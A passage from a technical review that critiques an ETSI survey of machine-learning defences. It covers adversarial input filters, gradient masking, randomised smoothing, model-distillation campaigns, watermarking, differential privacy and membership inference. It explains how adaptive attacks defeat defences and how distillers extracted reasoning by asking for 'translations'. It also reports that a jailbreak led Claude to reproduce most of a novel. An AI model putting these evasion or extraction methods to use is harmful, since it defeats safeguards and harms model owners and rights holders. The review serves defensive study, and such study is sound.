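Operators can try to clean or screen a model's inputs instead of hardening the model itself. JPEG compression was an early candidate because it discards fine detail that people barely notice, which is often where adversarial changes are made. ETSI describes a comparison of several transformations in which JPEG did best in most experiments. Other researchers then produced adversarial examples that survive compression. An adaptive attacker can do this by attacking the compression and the model as a single system.

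ETSI also lists two more elaborate transformations as effective, without qualification. Total variance minimisation smooths out small irregularities, and image quilting rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already broken both in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), reducing the defended model's accuracy to zero. ETSI cites that paper in the same clause, but for a different point.

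To detect attacks with feature squeezing, the operator reduces the number of shades in an image or blurs it slightly, runs both versions through the model, and flags the image if the answers differ too much. If the operator reduces 256 shades to 8, the remaining shades are about 36 apart. An attacker's change from 100 to 108 then disappears, because both values round to 109. But a change from 88 to 96 grows more than fourfold, because 88 rounds down to 73 and 96 rounds up to 109. An attacker who knows about the squeezing can look for changes that survive it. Warren He and colleagues did this with only slight distortion in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (2017). ETSI's entry on feature squeezing mentions no tests against attackers who know about the defence.

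MagNet combines detection with repair. Its detectors reject inputs that look very different from normal data. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal images, then reconstructs the rest, which should bring slightly altered images closer to clean ones. ETSI notes that MagNet needs considerable computation and calls it "less effective" against a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner. That wording is mild, since the title of the paper ETSI cites says that MagNet is not robust to adversarial examples. In another paper that ETSI cites, the same two researchers bypassed ten detection methods.

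The early results for these defences were mostly genuine, but they came from tests with attacks aimed at the unprotected model. The results show that a filter can stop an attacker who doesn't know it is there. ETSI thinks a breakable defence may suffice in that situation, which lasts only until the attacker learns about the filter.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

Many failed defences share a flaw called gradient masking. PGD and similar attacks need the gradient to determine which way to change the input. Rounding turns a smooth slope into a staircase that is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. The damaging inputs still exist, but the usual method of finding them no longer works.

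Attackers can get around gradient masking with simple techniques. If the defence uses rounding, they can replace it with a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient, and keep the real rounding when they check the result. If the defence adds randomness, such as a randomly chosen level of compression, they can average the gradient over many random draws. ETSI describes both techniques and rightly concludes that gradient masking is much less effective than it first seemed.

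Defensive distillation hides the gradient less obviously. The developer trains a teacher network, then trains a second network on the teacher's probabilities instead of plain labels. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a "temperature", which makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer sets the temperature back to 1 after training. A lead of 100 points for one class over another means odds of about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 100, but about 10⁴³ to 1 at a temperature of 1. The computer then rounds the winning probability to exactly 1, and the gradient practically vanishes. Carlini and Wagner got around this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) by working with the raw scores, and their attacks succeeded every time.

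Because such defences look strong in standard tests, Croce and colleagues restrict which models they admit to their ranking, RobustBench. A model must generally have usable gradients, contain no randomness, and not run an optimisation procedure for each input. They also welcome adaptive attacks on the models they list. One entry, MeanSparse, takes the leading model and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. Under an attack that uses a smooth approximation of the added operation, it scores 73.10%, slightly below the model without it.

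### Certified robustness

Certification aims to end this contest by proving that no permitted change to a given input can alter the model's answer. A complete method always determines whether such a change exists. An incomplete method may fail to certify an input even when it is safe. Suppose an incomplete method calculates that, under any permitted change, the score for "cat" stays above 2.1 and the score for "dog" stays below 1.8. If those are the only two classes, the answer is certain to be "cat". If a rougher estimate puts the lower limit for "cat" at 1.5, the method can't certify the input, even if the true limit is 2.1.

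Complete methods are more informative than incomplete ones but very slow. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) limits complete methods to networks with about 100,000 activations, a moderate size even then. ETSI likewise reports that complete methods only work on small networks and that incomplete ones can handle practical sizes. However, it lists a paper on mixed integer programming under incomplete methods, while Cohen and colleagues classify that technique as exact, which is another term for complete.

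Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it doesn't analyse the network at all. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs them all through the model, and takes the most common answer. A small adversarial change makes little difference among much larger random ones. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning answer can't change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

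R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer, p_B that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28. Their difference is 2.56, and R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This radius of 0.64 is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach it by changing one value by 163 shades out of 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 shades each. The RobustBench rule for CIFAR-10 allows a change of 8 shades in all 3,072 values at once, which is a distance of about 1.74. A certificate for 0.64 doesn't cover a change that large, so it may not cover the relevant attack even if the proof is correct.

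On ImageNet, one of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers got 67% of images right and could certify 49% as both right and safe within a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 3, the most they could certify was 12%. Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, so the operator estimates them by sampling, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer 12% of the time, and an attacker may be able to make this happen more often.

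ETSI describes randomised smoothing incorrectly. It says the developer trains a model on noisy data, uses it to find the most probable class for each example, and trains a "final model" on those labels. Cohen and colleagues train only one network, with noise, and the protection comes from the vote at prediction time. A developer who followed ETSI's description would end up with an ordinary network and no certificate, and would not learn that every prediction needs a hundred or more queries. The mistake also affects how ETSI classifies smoothing. ETSI lists it under methods that change the model, but an operator could add the vote to any model that copes well with noise.

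### Later guidance and prompt injection

NIST covers the same subject in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025, 2025), which *Auto-ART* (2026) calls the authoritative taxonomy of attacks and mitigations. ETSI's survey cites an early draft of NIST's taxonomy. Of the many defences against evasion, NIST identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as those that have proved resilient, but says all three trade accuracy for robustness and need extra computing. NIST's list omits input filters, gradient masking and distillation, which take up much of ETSI's clause on evasion.

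Developers have tried similar defences against prompt injection, such as screening incoming text with filters and training language models on examples of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including filters and specially trained models. In the original evaluations, the reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences.

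## Defences against model copying and training-data extraction

Model stealing can mean taking a model's parameters or building a substitute by querying it. ETSI treats parameter theft as an ordinary data confidentiality problem. The owner can encrypt the parameters and run the model on secure hardware that protects memory. Some attackers work out the parameters from side channels, such as how much time or power a calculation takes, and the owner can disguise them. These measures do not stop an attacker from building a substitute by querying the model through its normal interface.

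### Limiting and blurring the answers

The simplest defence against a substitute is a limit on queries, which EN 304 223 also gives as an example. How much it helps depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Logistic regression, a simple model, calculates the probability p of a "yes" from a weighted sum of its inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

If the API returns p exactly, each query gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant b. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, so 101 well-chosen queries reveal all of them, and any query limit strict enough to prevent this would be too strict for customers. Copying a large neural network takes far more queries, so a limit at least slows the attacker down.

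Rounding the probabilities makes the equations approximate. ETSI reports that rounding worked as a defence for decision trees but not for some other models. A decision tree sorts each input into one of many end points, each with its own confidence score, and the attacker uses the score to recognise the end point. Scores of 0.9134 and 0.9127 identify two end points, but both round to 0.91. In other models, a rounded score still gives the approximate confidence, and the attacker can recover some of the lost precision with more queries.

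Boundary differential privacy randomises a model's answers close to the line between two classes. According to ETSI, this stops attackers from locating the line more precisely than a set limit, however many queries they send. Honest customers with borderline cases also get the least reliable answers, and in medicine or lending those may be the cases for which they wanted a model.

### Detecting an attempt to copy

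PRADA detects attempts to copy a model while they are under way. For each new query, the operator measures the distance to the nearest earlier query that received the same label. For a normal customer, these distances tend to form a bell curve. Many copying attacks start from a few real examples and alter them in small, regular steps, so the distances bunch together. For example, if an attacker makes each new image by altering an old one by a distance of 0.1, many of the measurements will be 0.1 or less. The operator runs a statistical test for a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor. The method requires no knowledge of the model or its training data.

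ETSI writes that PRADA "can detect all prior model extraction attacks with no false positives", and soon afterwards that attackers can evade it by imitating normal queries. Both statements can be true because the earlier attacks made no attempt to look normal, but the first is then evidence only about attackers who aren't trying to evade detection. The absence of false alarms in an experiment is also weak evidence that a commercial service would have none, since a customer who submits successive frames from a security camera might produce similarly bunched distances between queries.

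Another method in the survey is harder to evade by imitating normal queries, because it measures what an attacker could have learned. A monitor trains its own decision tree on the answers each customer has received, and warns the model's owner when that tree becomes too accurate. It can also pool the answers of several customers who may be colluding. However, ETSI describes the method only for decision trees, and training a copy of a large language model for every customer would be too expensive.

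### Distillation through commercial APIs

Copying is now a large practical problem for developers of language models. They call it distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers do this legitimately with their own models, but competitors can do it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would have to be very low to have much effect. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

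That mixing closely resembles the evasion ETSI warned about with PRADA. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts instead. A single request for an expert data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are not. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing also helped identify the accounts.

Detection did not end the copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), make similar accusations in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts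 that immediately use their full allowance, to share information, and to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. This last measure applies the older idea of blurring outputs only to customers under suspicion. The agencies also say that distillers check the quality of the responses they collect to detect such countermeasures.

The most valuable material is the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a task. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that in an experiment by Anthropic, a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Showing customers only a summary is a modern counterpart of rounding, but distillers have found ways around it. Anthropic describes one who asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages, and another who tried over 12,000 requests,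 each with a different technique, and then used the successful ones on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that got the models to reproduce protected reasoning without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

Both companies report large improvements since. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that the amount of data harvested has fallen by around 90 to 99%, though this can hardly include campaigns it has not noticed. New API accounts can no longer edit the conversation that precedes the reasoning, and classifiers block extraction attempts, with a false alarm rate below 0.1% according to 许. In an internal OpenAI test, extraction succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026) in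 *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Even at 0.2%, a trial of 12,000 techniques would find about 24 that work. O’Shei also objects that customers need the reasoning because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

### Proving that a model is a copy

Watermarking helps a model's owner prove theft afterwards. The developer adds marked examples with preset labels to the training data, such as pictures of cars with a certain word in the corner, labelled "aeroplane". The mark acts as a backdoor trigger. To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it marked pictures of cars through its API. If the model labels 18 out of 20 as "aeroplane", the result is unlikely to be a coincidence.

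ETSI says that the watermark carries over when someone steals a model's parameters. It doesn't claim this for substitutes, which learn from the original model's answers to the attacker's queries. If none of those queries contains the mark, the substitute has no examples from which to learn the response to it. ETSI also points out that a watermark doesn't prevent copying, and that an owner may never hear of a copy that the thief keeps private.

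Since a watermark is a backdoor, tools that remove backdoors can remove it too. Fine-pruning cannot distinguish an owner's mark from an attacker's trigger. *Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that watermarks can be removed without knowing beforehand what they look like. A thief can do this deliberately, but a customer who cleans a licensed model may also do it by accident. Backdoor scanners could also flag a legitimate watermark. ETSI's survey recommends both kinds of tool, so its remark that researchers are still studying how defences interfere with one another applies to the defences in its own table.

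Fingerprinting tests whether a model is a copy without changing the original. The owner searches for inputs near the boundary between two classes, where independently trained models are likely to disagree, and records the original's answers. If a suspect model gives the same answers to most of these inputs, it is probably a copy. A variant uses adversarial examples that fool the original and models derived from it, but not independently trained models, so it can also detect copies made by querying the original. ETSI calls this variant robust to almost all ways of deriving a copy, but says that strong adaptive attacks can still remove the fingerprint.

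### Differential privacy

Attackers who want the training data take advantage of the fact that models often behave differently on examples they have seen. Differential privacy limits this difference. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result. δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a certain patient's record was or wasn't in the data. If δ is negligible, studying the model can raise their confidence to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This is 52.5% for an ε of 0.1, 73% for 1, 88% for 2 and 99.97% for 8. The limit holds for every attack, including one by someone who has the model's parameters. ETSI's description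 contains no formula or values of ε, so it doesn't convey that "differentially private" can mean very strong protection or almost no guarantee.

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) applies the idea during training. The developer draws a random batch of B examples and calculates the gradient gᵢ of each one separately. They shorten any gradient longer than a limit C, add random noise to the sum, and use the average to update the parameters θ:

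g̃ = (1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ],  θ ← θ − η·g̃

where η is the step size. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to 1 and one of length 0.6 stays as it is. ETSI leaves out the shortening and attributes the privacy to the noise alone. But without a limit, one unusual record could produce a gradient too large for the noise to hide. The same limit serves as gradient shaping against poisoning, so these two defences support each other. Watermarking may fare worse under DP-SGD, since it depends on the model learning a few odd examples.

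ETSI warns that DP-SGD significantly reduces the accuracy of large models on complex data. This happens because each parameter receives its own noise, and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If a model has a million parameters and the noise in each is typically of size 1, the total length is about 1,000. With a batch of 1,000 examples and the clipping bound C set to 1, the averaged noise is as long as the averaged gradient can be. A batch of 100,000 makes the averaged noise a hundred times smaller, but requires far more data and computing.

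In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, Chu and colleagues reached 97% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8, about 1.3 and 7 percentage points below their own networks trained without differential privacy. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), De, Berrada and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 81.4% at the same ε, still well short of the roughly 95% that ordinary networks achieve. When they started from a network trained on other images, they reached 86.7% on ImageNet, about 4 points below the best result without privacy. In that case, the privacy guarantee covers the ImageNet data but not the earlier images.

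Language models show a similar loss of performance. Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a billion-parameter model, entirely with DP-SGD at an ε of 2, and found it about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years before. Domingo-Ferrer likewise warns of double-digit drops in accuracy at settings that give meaningful privacy. ETSI's conclusion therefore still holds for models trained privately from the start, but is too pessimistic for adapting a model already trained on public data.

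PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) bases its privacy guarantee on a noisy vote among models. The developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains one teacher model on each. The teachers then label examples for a student model by voting, with random noise added to each count. Suppose 250 teachers vote on a picture, with 180 for "cat", 50 for "dog" and 20 for "fox". Noise of −6, +9 and +2 changes the totals to 174, 59 and 22, and "cat" still wins. Removing one person's record affects only one teacher, so it can lower the "cat" count by at most one vote, and the noise conceals that change. If the vote were 126 to 124, the noise might well decide the result, so the student would learn little about any one teacher.

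In PATE, only the student model is released, and each answer it receives from the teachers uses up some of the privacy allowance. Splitting the data also leaves each teacher with little to train on. If 50,000 records are divided among 250 teachers, each gets only 200. ETSI rightly notes that PATE is hard to achieve without losing usefulness.

### Disguising confidence scores

MemGuard changes the confidence scores a model returns, but not the model itself. It assumes that the attacker uses a classifier to decide from these scores whether a record was in the training data. The operator adds noise that turns the scores into adversarial examples, causing the attacker's classifier to make mistakes. ETSI concludes that the attacker then "cannot successfully launch membership inference attack", but this is true only of attackers who rely on the scores.

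MemGuard leaves the predicted label unchanged, and an attacker can infer membership from the label alone. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) altered an input step by step until its label changed. Training examples tend to withstand larger alterations. Their attacks worked about as well as those that use scores, and MemGuard did not stop them. Of the defences they tested, only differential privacy and strong regularisation, which penalises large parameters, protected against all the attacks. Differential privacy did so even with an ε too large to guarantee much privacy. ETSI's other method of this kind, prediction purification, makes scores less spread out with little loss of accuracy, but it too conceals only the scores.

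### Memorised text in language models

A language model can leak its training data more directly, by writing it out. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue. Adding noise to confidence scores does not prevent this kind of leak, because the training data appears in the generated text.

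Google gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from a training document, checked whether it continued with the next 50, and found no detectable memorisation. The model's differential privacy guarantee applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens and weakens with repetition. If a passage occurs in ten sequences, the effective ε is 20 instead of 2. A famous novel appears in many places on the web, so differential privacy protects it much less than a patient's record that occurs once.
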